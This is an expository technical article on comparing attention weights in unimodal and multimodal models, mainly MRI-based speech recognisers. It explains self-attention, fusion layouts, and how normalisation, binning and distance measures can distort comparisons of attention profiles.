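# Comparing attention in unimodal and multimodal models to see whether an added input changes what a model relies on

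## The question, and the attention weights used to answer it

Speech recognisers turn recorded speech into words, or into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language. In *Towards disentangling the contributions of articulation and acoustics in multimodal phoneme recognition*, Foley, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one recogniser on the voice of a man talking inside an MRI scanner, and another on the same audio plus the scanner's video of his vocal tract. At one point he says "a roll", and the video shows the tip of his tongue moving into place for the *r* before the *a* is audible. The model with video therefore has evidence of the *r* earlier than the model with only audio. Does it also use different moments of the recording?

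To find out, Foley and colleagues compared the two models' attention weights, the numbers that set how much each moment draws on every other moment. With audio alone, attention focused on the middle of the *a* and spread over the *r* and the *o*. With video added, it focused on the start of the *a* and the late part of the *r*. This could mean that adding video changed what the model relies on, depending on what an attention weight is and how the two signals enter the model.

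A modality is a kind of input, such as audio, video, still images or text, and different modalities usually come from different sensors. A unimodal model receives one modality, and a multimodal model receives two or more. The two recognisers in the "a roll" comparison came from separate training runs, so they can differ for reasons unrelated to the video.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

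Most researchers who add a modality compare only error rates. When Foley and colleagues added video to audio, the phoneme error rate rose from 0.21 to 0.26. By that measure the video didn't help and may have hurt, but the attention weights changed. In a 2024 study, *Towards Speech Classification from Acoustic and Vocal Tract data in Real-time MRI*, Yue, Proctor and colleagues instead added audio to MRI video. Accuracy rose from 80.24% to 87.86%, and the attention weights changed there too.

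A loss in accuracy may also come from how the signals are combined. *Whisper-Flamingo* (Rouditchenko, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of adding video of the speaker's lips to Whisper, a speech recogniser trained only on audio. On speech with loud background chatter, the audio-only version had a word error rate of 12.6%. Adding the video features to the audio before Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the input, lowered the rate to 10.0%. Merging them after the encoder raised it to 16.5%, and using extra layers that look up the video separately lowered it to 7.0%. All three methods used video features from the same lip-reading model, so testing only the merger after the encoder would have wrongly suggested that lip video reduces accuracy.

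A good score also doesn't show how much a model uses the video. Lin and Harte (2024), in *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, measured how many decibels of noise the video makes up for in three recognisers. They found that a low word error rate did not guarantee a large benefit from the video, since the audio side may simply be very good. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, removed all the video from six audio-visual recognisers at test time, and on clean speech the error rates stayed close to those of the full systems. Their more basic objection is that accuracy counts right answers, while a model can draw heavily on the video and still get the word wrong. A measure of how much a model uses the video should therefore not depend on whether the transcript is correct.

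So researchers look inside the model, and attention weights are the easiest thing to find there.

### Self-attention

The attention weights come from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. It works on a sequence of tokens. In text a token is a word or a piece of one, in an image it can be a small square patch, and in speech it is usually a short slice of time. Each token is a vector (a list of numbers), and three learned matrices turn it into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model uses the queries and keys only to set the weights, and it passes along the values.

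Take position $i$. The model computes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$, itself included, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the output $o_i$ is the average of the values $v_j$ under those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

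Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the model barely learns when the softmax receives large scores. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes each row of weights sum to 1.

That last property matters a good deal for comparisons. Suppose a recogniser has three moments to attend to, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token with a score of 2 is added, the first three weights fall to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, although nothing about those three moments has changed. Each weight is a share of the total attention, and the weights sum to one even at a position for which no token is useful.

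Each such calculation is called a head. A transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one head can put most of its weight on neighbouring tokens while another puts it on tokens across the sentence. The model then joins their outputs and projects them back into a single vector per token. A layer consists of these heads and a small network that processes each position separately, and a transformer stacks several layers. The original transformer's encoder had six layers with eight heads each, and Foley and colleagues' recogniser had three layers with four heads each. Their average clip lasted 2.95 seconds at 99 frames a second, or about 290 positions, so every head produced a table of about 85,000 weights per clip. Text-generating models use a mask to set the weights on later positions to zero, but a speech encoder normally has no mask, so each moment can attend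 to what follows it.

"The model attends to the *r*" means that the *r* columns of such a table contain large numbers. The table leaves out other ways information moves through the model. Each layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at that position, so a token keeps a copy of itself whatever the weights are. After the first layer, each position also contains information from other positions. The recogniser in the "a roll" case is a Conformer, a transformer variant with an added convolution that blends each position with its neighbours. Its window here is 31 frames, or roughly a third of a second, which is longer than most phonemes. Foley and colleagues took their weights from the last layer, where attention to the start of the *a* may well fetch information that came from the *r*.

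### Three ways of joining two modalities

What an attention weight can show about modalities depends on the model's layout. Three layouts cover most cases, and all are in use. *M2S-AVSR* (2026), which proposes its own recogniser, lists feature-level concatenation, attention-based fusion and gated visual injection among current strategies.

In feature concatenation, the model joins the audio and video vectors from the same moment end to end into one longer token. AV-HuBERT, the audio-visual speech model that Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, does this at every frame. The recogniser of Foley and colleagues does the same. They write that they join the features "along the temporal dimension", but the shape they give, $t \times 2D$, keeps the number of moments the same and doubles the number of features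 in each. The two signals must run at the same rate, so Foley and colleagues stretched the audio features to match the video.

There is one token per moment, and therefore one weight per moment. Write $x_j$ for the audio and $y_j$ for the video at moment $j$. Because a matrix acts on the two halves of the long vector separately and adds the results, the query at $i$ is $Ax_i + By_i$ and the key at $j$ is $Cx_j + Dy_j$, with $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ the corresponding blocks of the learned matrices. The score is then a sum of four terms:

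$$q_i \cdot k_j = Ax_i \cdot Cx_j + Ax_i \cdot Dy_j + By_i \cdot Cx_j + By_i \cdot Dy_j$$

The softmax receives only the sum of the four terms. A large weight on moment $j$ can come from the sound, the picture, or a match between the two, so under feature concatenation we can see from a weight which moment the model attends to, but not which modality. One could compute the four terms separately at the input, but after a layer has mixed the audio and visual halves, they can no longer be separated. Feature concatenation does make comparisons easier, because the unimodal and multimodal models share a time axis and their attention tables have the same size.

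Token concatenation keeps separate tokens for each modality and joins them in one sequence, which is the usual layout of large multimodal models. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as $[E_V, E_A, E_t]$, with video tokens followed by audio tokens and text tokens, though models often interleave the video and audio. Llama-AVSR, introduced in *Large Language Models are Strong Audio-Visual Speech Recognition Learners* (Cappellazzo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), uses the same design for speech recognition. Each attention weight in this layout belongs to a token from one modality, so we can read from it both the moment and the modality the model attends to.

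All tokens share one unit of attention, as in the example with the fourth token, so adding tokens from one modality leaves less for the others. How many tokens each modality gets is a design decision. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) describes how Llama-AVSR shortens its inputs by averaging, for instance by a factor of 16 for audio and 5 for video. The encoders produce about 50 audio features and 25 video features a second, so averaging leaves roughly three audio tokens and five video tokens per second. If all scores were equal, video would get more than 60% of the attention those two modalities receive, purely because of the averaging.

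Cross-attention keeps the modalities in separate sequences. The queries come from one place and the keys and values from another, an arrangement the original transformer already used to let its decoder, the part that writes the output, consult the encoded input. Whisper-Flamingo inserts layers of this type into Whisper's decoder:

$$x' = x + \tanh(g) \times \mathrm{Attn}(x, v)$$

where $x$ is the decoder's current state (normalised before it enters the attention), $v$ the video features and $g$ a learned number, the gate. Since the video has its own layers, the two signals can run at different rates. The weights show which moments of the video the decoder reads. They cannot show how much the video counts against the audio, because the row over the video sums to 1 on its own. The gate makes this vivid. Rouditchenko and colleagues start training with $g = 0$, and $\tanh(0) = 0$, so at that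 point the model distributes a full unit of attention over the video while the video has no effect whatever on the output.

The names of these layouts vary from paper to paper. In Xu, Zhu and Clifton's survey *Multimodal Learning with Transformers* (2022), "early concatenation" means token concatenation. A table in the survey lists AV-HuBERT under that term, although Shi and colleagues state that they concatenate channel by channel within each frame. The survey's "early summation" adds the two modalities' vectors at each position. As with feature concatenation, each moment then has a single attention weight, which cannot be separated by modality.

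### Attention, information and reliance

"The model uses the video" can mean that certain positions receive large attention weights. It can also mean that the model's internal vectors contain visual information, which an experimenter can establish by decoding them. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) does this kind of work on AV-HuBERT, examining how the model encodes visemes, the visual counterparts of phonemes. Or it can mean that the output depends on the video and would change if somebody removed or altered it. This dependence, called reliance, is what most people want to know about.

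Attention weights can differ from what a model relies on for several mechanical reasons. An attention head multiplies its weights by value vectors to produce its output, and as Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, the weights don't reflect the content of those values. A large weight on a value vector near zero therefore adds almost nothing to the output. The model also computes the weights before it picks the next word, so they are the same for the word it chooses and the words it rejects. A position can also carry information from elsewhere. For example, a word the model has already written may carry information about a sound from earlier in the clip, and an audio token may contain information from the video. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, calls attention-based explanations of multimodal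 models untrustworthy, though others dispute this.

Selvakumar and colleagues looked at all three in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that receives video and sound and can describe both in words. They tested it on 500 clips, half with the original soundtrack swapped for another. Up to layer 5, 40–50% of the attention from the words the model was generating went to the audio tokens. After that, the figure dropped to nearly zero, while attention to video rose to 20–40% in layers 15 to 30. Someone who looked only at the later layers would conclude that the model ignores sound.

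Yet the model still held information about the audio. When the researchers decoded the vectors at the audio positions as if they were about to become output words, they got "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. These words appeared mainly in the last five layers, where the audio tokens received almost no attention. Another language model judged how well the text captured the real sounds. The decoded words scored 61.4%, against 23% for the captions the original model wrote when sound and picture conflicted. The gap is large, though the two scores are not strictly comparable, since the decoded words get credit for any sound that turns up among them and a caption covers only a selection.

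To test reliance, they blocked attention from the generated words to one modality at a time. On clips with their own soundtrack, blocking the audio did not make the description of the sounds worse, apparently because the model could infer them from the picture. On the swapped clips, blocking the video in the deeper layers made the description of the sounds better. This test is incomplete because the block cuts only the direct path from the audio to the generated words. The prompt tokens, which received 60–100% of the attention in every layer, can still carry information from the audio to those words.

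## From attention matrices to a difference over time

The recogniser of Foley and colleagues produces twelve attention tables for a single clip, with about a million weights in all, which is too many to compare across two models by eye. Researchers reduce each model's tables to an attention profile, which gives one number for how much attention each moment receives from the rest of the clip. They then subtract one profile from the other. Every step discards information, and some steps can make a small change look large.

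### Layers, heads and queries

$\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Comparing these weights between models first requires choosing a layer, because attention patterns change with depth. In the image models that *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) examines, patches in the early layers attend mostly to themselves and their neighbours, while in the last layers almost all patches attend to the same few. *Omni-modal Compression can be Surprisingly Simple* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that receive video and sound, where attention is spread broadly over time in shallow layers and concentrated in deep ones. The two modalities already differ in the first layer, where the most attended fifth of the time windows received 27–29% of the attention to video but 43–46% of the attention to audio. A comparison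 at one layer may therefore find a shift that is absent at another, and layer 3 may not have the same function in two separately trained models.

The same goes for heads. Head 2 of one model has no natural counterpart in the other, so researchers average over all $H$ heads:

$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

Averaging across heads discards any differences between them. If one head attends only to the first moment and another only to the third, the average is the same as for two heads that each split their attention evenly between those two moments.

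The next average runs down each column of the table, over the $n$ positions that do the attending:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

The numbers $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the attention profile. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call the same quantity column mass. As a small example, take a clip of three moments, with head-averaged weights $U$ from a unimodal model and $M$ from a multimodal one:

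$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The column averages are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for $U$ and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for $M$. Each row sums to 1, so each profile does too. The first moment's average is 0.2 higher in $M$ than in $U$, and the other two are each 0.1 lower.

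The profiles no longer show which moments the attention came from. The first moment's attention to itself rose only from 0.6 to 0.7. Most of its gain came from the second moment, whose attention to it rose from 0.2 to 0.5, and from the third. The profiles can lose much more information than this. If every moment attends only to itself, the profile is flat, exactly as it would be if every moment spread its attention evenly over the whole clip. The profile is also flat if each moment spreads its attention evenly over its own phoneme. This last pattern is realistic, since *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (2020) describes attention tables with clear blocks along the diagonal, whose borders correlate with phoneme boundaries. Two models could differ greatly in how much of their attention stays within phonemes and still have identical profiles.

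In a text generator, the mask on later positions skews the profile toward earlier tokens. With three tokens and even attention, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and their average, the profile, is (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). The first token has the largest value only because all three positions can attend to it.

### What z-scoring does to a profile

The average value in a profile is always $1/n$, so it shrinks as the sequence grows. The values also vary with the form of the input and with the model. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) gave models the same passage as a recording, a picture of a page and plain text. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, a text token received about nine times as much attention as an audio token, although the model answered 33 of 40 questions correctly from the text and 32 from the audio. The whole recording received 10% of the attention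 in that model and 23% in the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

Researchers who want comparable numbers often z-score the profile. They subtract its mean $\mu$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z_j = \frac{p_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For the small example, this gives (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71) for the unimodal model and (1.34, −0.27, −1.07) for the multimodal one. The differences change from +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 to about +2.04, −1.68 and −0.36. The second and third moments each lost 0.1 of attention, but the second now seems to have lost more than four times as much as the third.

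This happens because each profile is scaled by its own standard deviation. The unimodal profile is nearly flat, with a standard deviation of 0.047, so its second moment scores 1.41 despite being only 0.067 above its mean. The multimodal profile has a standard deviation of 0.125, so its third moment scores only −1.07 even though it is 0.133 below its mean.

Z-scoring also removes any difference in how concentrated the attention is. The profiles (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) have identical z-scores, though the second model puts 50% more attention on the middle moment. The nearly uniform profile (0.333, 0.334, 0.333) has the same z-scores too. If adding video only sharpens the attention, the z-scored comparison shows no difference, and if one profile is almost flat, z-scoring scales its tiny variations up to the same standard deviation as the other profile's.

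An attention sink makes this worse. A sink is a token that takes a large share of the attention whatever its meaning, because each position's attention weights must sum to one. Kim and colleagues cite a language model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention until its developers added a gate after the attention step, which cut the share to 4.8%. Suppose one of the 290 positions in a speech clip took 46.7%, with the rest spread evenly. If attention to another position then doubled, its z-score would rise by only about 0.07. If the second model had no such sink, the same doubling would raise the z-score far more, and the two z-scored profiles would differ almost everywhere. In the audio-video models of *Omni-modal Compression can be Surprisingly Simple*, sinks appeared mainly near the start of the video and the end of the audio, so adding a modality could plausibly move them.

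Under feature concatenation, z-scoring is unnecessary for a single clip, because both profiles cover the same moments and sum to 1, so one can subtract them directly. A common scale is necessary only when pooling clips of different lengths. Multiplying each profile by $n$ would provide one. It would give a moment with an even share the value 1 in every clip and keep concentrated profiles concentrated. Scaling each profile to run from 0 to 1 is no improvement on z-scores. The example becomes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0.33, 0), which no longer shows the third moment's loss.

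The order of the steps also matters. Z-scoring the whole table before averaging over queries gives absolute differences of 1.08, 0.52 and 0.56 in the example, so the two equal losses stay nearly equal. Foley and colleagues write that they z-scored "after averaging across the attention heads", which fits either order. Yue and colleagues z-score each head's table and set every value below one standard deviation to zero. Applying such a cut-off to the two z-scored profiles above would leave only the second moment in one and only the first in the other, so all the attention would appear to have moved when only a fifth of it had.

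### Cutting out segments and dividing them into bins

To study phonemes, researchers keep only the part of the profile between a phoneme's start and end, often with a small margin on either side for the influence of neighbouring sounds. The values still describe attention from the entire clip, because the average over queries comes before the cut. The cut removes information about where attention went when it left the phoneme. Z-scoring after the cut instead of before also removes the phoneme's overall level, so a sound that gained attention evenly throughout shows no change.

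Phonemes differ in length, so researchers divide each one into the same number of time bins and average within each bin. With $T_k$ for the set of positions that fall in bin $k$:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{j \in T_k} z_j$$

Relative time allows a tenth of a short consonant to be compared with a tenth of a long vowel, but it discards duration. The first bin covers 5 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond sound and 30 milliseconds of a 300-millisecond one. A delay that is constant in milliseconds therefore falls in different bins for different phonemes, and averaging across phonemes spreads it over several bins.

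A more basic problem is that short segments have too few frames to fill ten bins. At 99 frames a second, a frame lasts about 10 milliseconds, so any segment under 101 milliseconds has fewer than ten frames. If a segment has four frames and the midpoint of each frame decides its bin, the frames land in bins 2, 4, 7 and 9, and the other six bins stay empty. Spacing the frames from the start of the segment to the end puts them in bins 1, 4, 7 and 10 instead. Short phonemes therefore contribute nothing to the outermost bins under the first rule but always contribute to them under the second. Either way, the average curve over many phonemes draws on different sets of sounds from one bin to the next.

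One can fill the gaps by repeating frames or interpolating between them, but the ten bins still contain only four measurements. Neighbouring bins hold copies or blends of the same values, so a curve through them looks smoother than the data justify. With interpolation from end to end, the first and last bins each hold a single frame, while most inner bins blend two, which cancels part of the noise. Since noise inflates absolute differences, the differences in the first and last bins can be larger for that reason alone.

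Margins add to this if the bins include them. With 25 milliseconds on either side, a 50-millisecond phoneme fills only the middle half of its segment, and the two outermost bins at each end lie entirely in the neighbouring sounds. For a 250-millisecond vowel, each margin is less than one bin wide. A large difference "at the edge of the phoneme" can therefore be a difference in attention to the neighbouring sound, more often for short phonemes.

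### Signed differences, absolute differences and distances

The last step is the subtraction, $d_k = b^{M}_k - b^{U}_k$. The sign of $d_k$ shows whether attention rose or fell. Over a whole raw profile, the signed differences sum to zero, because attention gained at one moment must come from another. Within a segment they need not sum to zero, and their sum shows whether the phoneme as a whole gained or lost attention.

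Signed differences can cancel in an average. If attention to the first bin rises by 0.2 in one *r* and falls by 0.2 in the next, the mean is zero. Averaging the absolute values $|d_k|$ gives 0.2, which shows that attention changed, but the result would be the same if it had risen in both. Absolute differences alone therefore can't support a claim that the multimodal model attends *earlier*. They are also never negative, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Reporting both averages takes no extra work.

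Other measures put a single number on the whole change. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two profiles $p$ and $q$ that each sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

It equals the share of attention one would have to move to turn one profile into the other, 0.2 in the example. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both profiles with their average, $m_j = (p_j + q_j)/2$:

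$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log_2 \frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

This runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles without overlap, and it gives more weight to changes that are large relative to the starting value. A rise from 0.01 to 0.06 adds nearly seventeen times as much to the total as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55, whereas both rises add the same amount to total variation. Both measures need non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so neither works on z-scores.

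Rank correlation ignores the sizes and compares only the order of the moments, from least to most attended.

| Measure | Value in the example | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | Where attention rose or fell | Changes that cancel across segments |
| Absolute difference | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | Where attention changed | Direction |
| Total variation | 0.2 | How much attention moved | Direction, location and distance |
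| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.03 | Overall change, including at rarely attended moments | Direction, location and distance |
| Rank correlation | 0 | A change in the order of moments | Sharpening or flattening that keeps the order |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.3 moments | How much attention moved, and how far | Direction |

The earth mover's distance multiplies each portion of attention by the distance it has to travel. The other measures in the table ignore distance, which is a serious limitation for questions about timing. If a narrow peak moves by one frame, total variation is close to its maximum, just as it would be if the peak moved by two seconds. The average position of the attention, $\sum_j j\,p_j$, is an even simpler measure. It falls from 2.0 to 1.7 in the example, and the sign of the change shows whether attention moved earlier or later on average.

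The mean squared difference between two z-scored profiles equals $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the raw profiles. In the example, $r$ is −0.19. Z-scored differences therefore measure whether the two curves have the same shape, but not how much attention moved.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) tested eight measures on maps that predict where people look in photographs. The controls were a uniform map and a map of where people had looked in a different photograph. The second map scored better than the uniform one on correlation (0.20 against 0.00) but far worse on Kullback–Leibler divergence, an asymmetric relative of Jensen–Shannon divergence (6.12 against 2.09, where lower is better). It had values near zero at places where people did look, and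 Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes such misses very heavily.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, compare attention using the same one-sided divergence, which they call relative entropy, and a cruder measure, the Jaccard distance. They take the top 20% most attended tokens in each model, combine the two sets, and compute the share of tokens that appear in only one of them. If each model has two top tokens and they share one, the distance is two thirds. The Jaccard distance ignores the many tokens with tiny weights, but it counts two tokens that swap places around the cut-off as a full disagreement even if their weights barely changed.

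### Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the missing common scale

Some researchers compare saliency maps instead of attention. These start from the output and use gradients, which measure how strongly a score would respond to a tiny change at some point in the model. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, which process an image as a stack of grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Write $F^k_{uv}$ for the value of map $k$ at cell $(u,v)$ and $y$ for the score of the chosen output, such as "dog". Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight for that map, then adds up the weighted maps:

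$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k F^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The result is a coarse 14 × 14 grid for the networks they mainly used. Taking the maximum with zero removes everything that counts against the chosen output. So in a comparison of models, a region that becomes evidence *against* "dog" once a caption is available looks the same as one that becomes irrelevant.

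Transformers have no obvious feature maps. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places in a single layer from which one could take them, including the attention table itself. The meaning of the heatmap depends on which one is used. Most of the 175 papers they found that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers don't fully explain how they adapted it.

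For text, a common choice is SmoothGrad, which *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced to sharpen noisy gradient maps of images. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in *AllenNLP Interpret*, adapt it to words. They add a little random noise to every word's vector, compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each vector, repeat this $N$ times and average. The length of the averaged gradient is the word's score:

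$$S_j = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon_s)}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert_2$$

*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) uses the same name for a method that takes the length of each gradient first and then averages the lengths. If two noisy runs give a word the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), averaging the gradients before taking the length gives the word a score of 0, while averaging the lengths gives it a score of 1.

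A model that reads a picture and a caption may thus come with a Grad-CAM map for the picture and SmoothGrad scores for the caption. These scores are in different units, so larger numbers on the caption don't show that the model relies more on the text. A Grad-CAM score is an activation times a gradient, a SmoothGrad score is the length of a gradient, and an attention weight is a share of a total. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) also points out that attribution can be positive or negative, that Grad-CAM and its relatives keep only the positive part, and that attention is not specific to any output.

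Even scores from the same method can be on different scales in different models. If a model's word vectors become ten times longer and the matrix that multiplies them becomes ten times smaller, the model computes the same outputs, but its gradients with respect to the word vectors are a tenth as large. Two training runs can differ in this scaling without any meaningful difference between the resulting models.

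Architecture also affects how well a method works. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on eight image models and checked how often the highest-scoring point fell inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM's point did so 98% of the time on a convolutional network but 55% of the time on one transformer variant, where the rate for a random point would have been about 61%. The methods' rankings on different models had an average correlation of only 0.35. If adding a modality also changes the architecture, the saliency maps may differ because the method works worse on one of the two models.

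Researchers usually deal with the scales by normalising. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) notes that this method depends entirely on the two most extreme values, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how a single outlier can flatten the rest of the map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects that dividing by the maximum suits a picture meant for the human eye but adds variance to any distance between two models. Dividing by the sum is steadier and allows a fair comparison of two models' image maps when both are made with the same method at the same layer, but it removes the total, which is needed to weigh the image against the text.

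## What the published comparisons found

The two most detailed comparisons of attention with and without an added modality use speech recorded inside an MRI scanner, with audio of the voice and video of the movements that produce it as the two modalities. Researchers have made similar comparisons for scientific figures with captions and for medical images, mostly with only a handful of examples.

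### Sounds and the movements behind them

Real-time MRI films the vocal tract while a person talks. It usually shows the midsagittal plane, the vertical slice that divides the head into left and right halves. *Advances in real-time magnetic resonance imaging of the vocal tract* (Toutios and Narayanan, 2016) describes the method as capturing the changing shape of the upper airway across this entire plane. A video of the face shows mainly the lips and jaw, but the MRI also shows the tongue, the soft palate and the throat down to the larynx.

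Phoneticians describe a consonant by its manner of articulation, place of articulation and voicing. Manner is how the speaker obstructs the air. A stop such as *t* blocks the air completely and then releases it. A fricative such as *s* forces it through a narrow gap, and an affricate, such as the *ch* in "church", begins as a stop and ends as a fricative. A nasal such as *m* sends the air through the nose, and the liquids *l* and *r* obstruct it only slightly. Place is where the obstruction occurs. Labials use the lips, coronals such as *t* and *s* use the front of the tongue, and velars such as *k* use the back of the tongue against the soft palate. A consonant is voiced if the vocal folds vibrate, which is the main difference between *b* and *p*.

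Sound and film differ in how well they reveal these properties. *Audio–Vision Contrastive Learning for Phonological Class Recognition* (2025) reports how well classifiers using the film, the sound or both labelled single moments of speech by ten American speakers. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1. For stops, such as *t* and *k*, it is high only if a classifier finds most of them and rarely labels other sounds as stops.

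| Class | Examples | Film only | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | p, t, k, b, d, g | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Nasal | m, n, ng | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fricative | s, z, f, sh | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Vowel | a, e, i, o, u | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Labial | p, b, m, f, v | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Alveolar (tongue tip behind the teeth) | t, d, n | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Velar | k, g, ng | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
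| Voiced | b, d, g, m, n | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Voiceless | p, t, k, s, sh | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Among these classes, the film beats the sound only for labials, which involve the easily visible lips. It does poorly on voicing, probably because the images don't fully show the vocal folds. A model with both inputs could therefore benefit from relying on them for different classes.

Sound and video also differ in timing because of coarticulation. Speakers start moving towards a sound before the previous one has ended, so the movements for neighbouring sounds overlap. In "soon", for example, the lips round for the vowel during the *s*. Video can show such a movement while its effect on the sound is still faint. A model that also receives video might therefore find useful evidence at moments that are of little use to a model with sound alone.

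### Adding sound to MRI video

Yue and colleagues started with video and added audio. Their data had 17 speakers saying 54 nonsense sequences, such as "apa", "udu" and "ini", with each of 18 consonants between two *a*s, two *u*s or two *i*s. The model had to identify the sequence.

The scanner recorded about 23 frames a second, and the researchers cut every utterance to 15 frames, or 647 milliseconds. They positioned this window by hand so that the middle frame showed the consonant at its target, such as closed lips for *p*. An image network turned each frame into 512 numbers, a small convolutional network did the same for the sound, and a transformer with two layers of eight heads classified each utterance as one of the 54 sequences. Yue and colleagues don't say along which axis they joined the two streams, but their attention plots have 15 positions for both models, as one would expect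 from feature concatenation.

Training used 14 speakers and testing used the other three, two women and a man. The accuracies of 80.24% and 87.86% correspond to 390 and 427 correct answers out of 486, a total that fits three speakers saying each of the 54 sequences three times. The bootstrap intervals, 78.19–82.3% and 85.79–89.51%, don't overlap, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of test utterances. But the intervals give little indication of whether it would hold for other speakers or another training run.

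Some of the gain was predictable, because the sound carries voicing. Yue and colleagues calculated that a classifier with no access to voicing would reach at most 77.78%. This is 14 out of 18, the expected score if it guesses within four pairs like *p* and *b* and gets everything else right. Their film-only model scored slightly higher, so the film may contain some trace of voicing. Adding an input can also lower accuracy. When they rebuilt an earlier model by Köse and Saraçlar for the same task, its accuracy fell from 39.02% with film alone to 21.34% with film and sound.

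Each utterance produces 16 attention matrices of 15 × 15 weights, one for each head in each layer. Yue and colleagues z-scored each matrix, applied their one-standard-deviation cut-off, averaged the 16 matrices, and applied the cut-off again. In the remaining values, the multimodal model put more attention on the middle frame, where the consonant is. They show this in detail for three utterances and in a larger plot for all 54 sequences from each test speaker. They write that the shift "likely accounts for some of the improved performance".

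The evidence for the shift consists of these plots. Yue and colleagues don't quantify the shift or explain how they reduced a 15 × 15 matrix to one value per frame. The two cut-offs can make a small shift look large, as in the earlier three-moment example. The plots average attention over both layers, so a shift in either layer could produce the result.

The consonant is always in the eighth frame, which is a more serious difficulty. A model that had learned to favour the eighth position, whatever it contained, would produce the same plots as one that had learned to find consonants. Rerunning the trained models with the window shifted a few frames left or right would distinguish the two explanations. With feature concatenation, a larger weight on the eighth frame could also reflect the sound at that moment as much as the picture.

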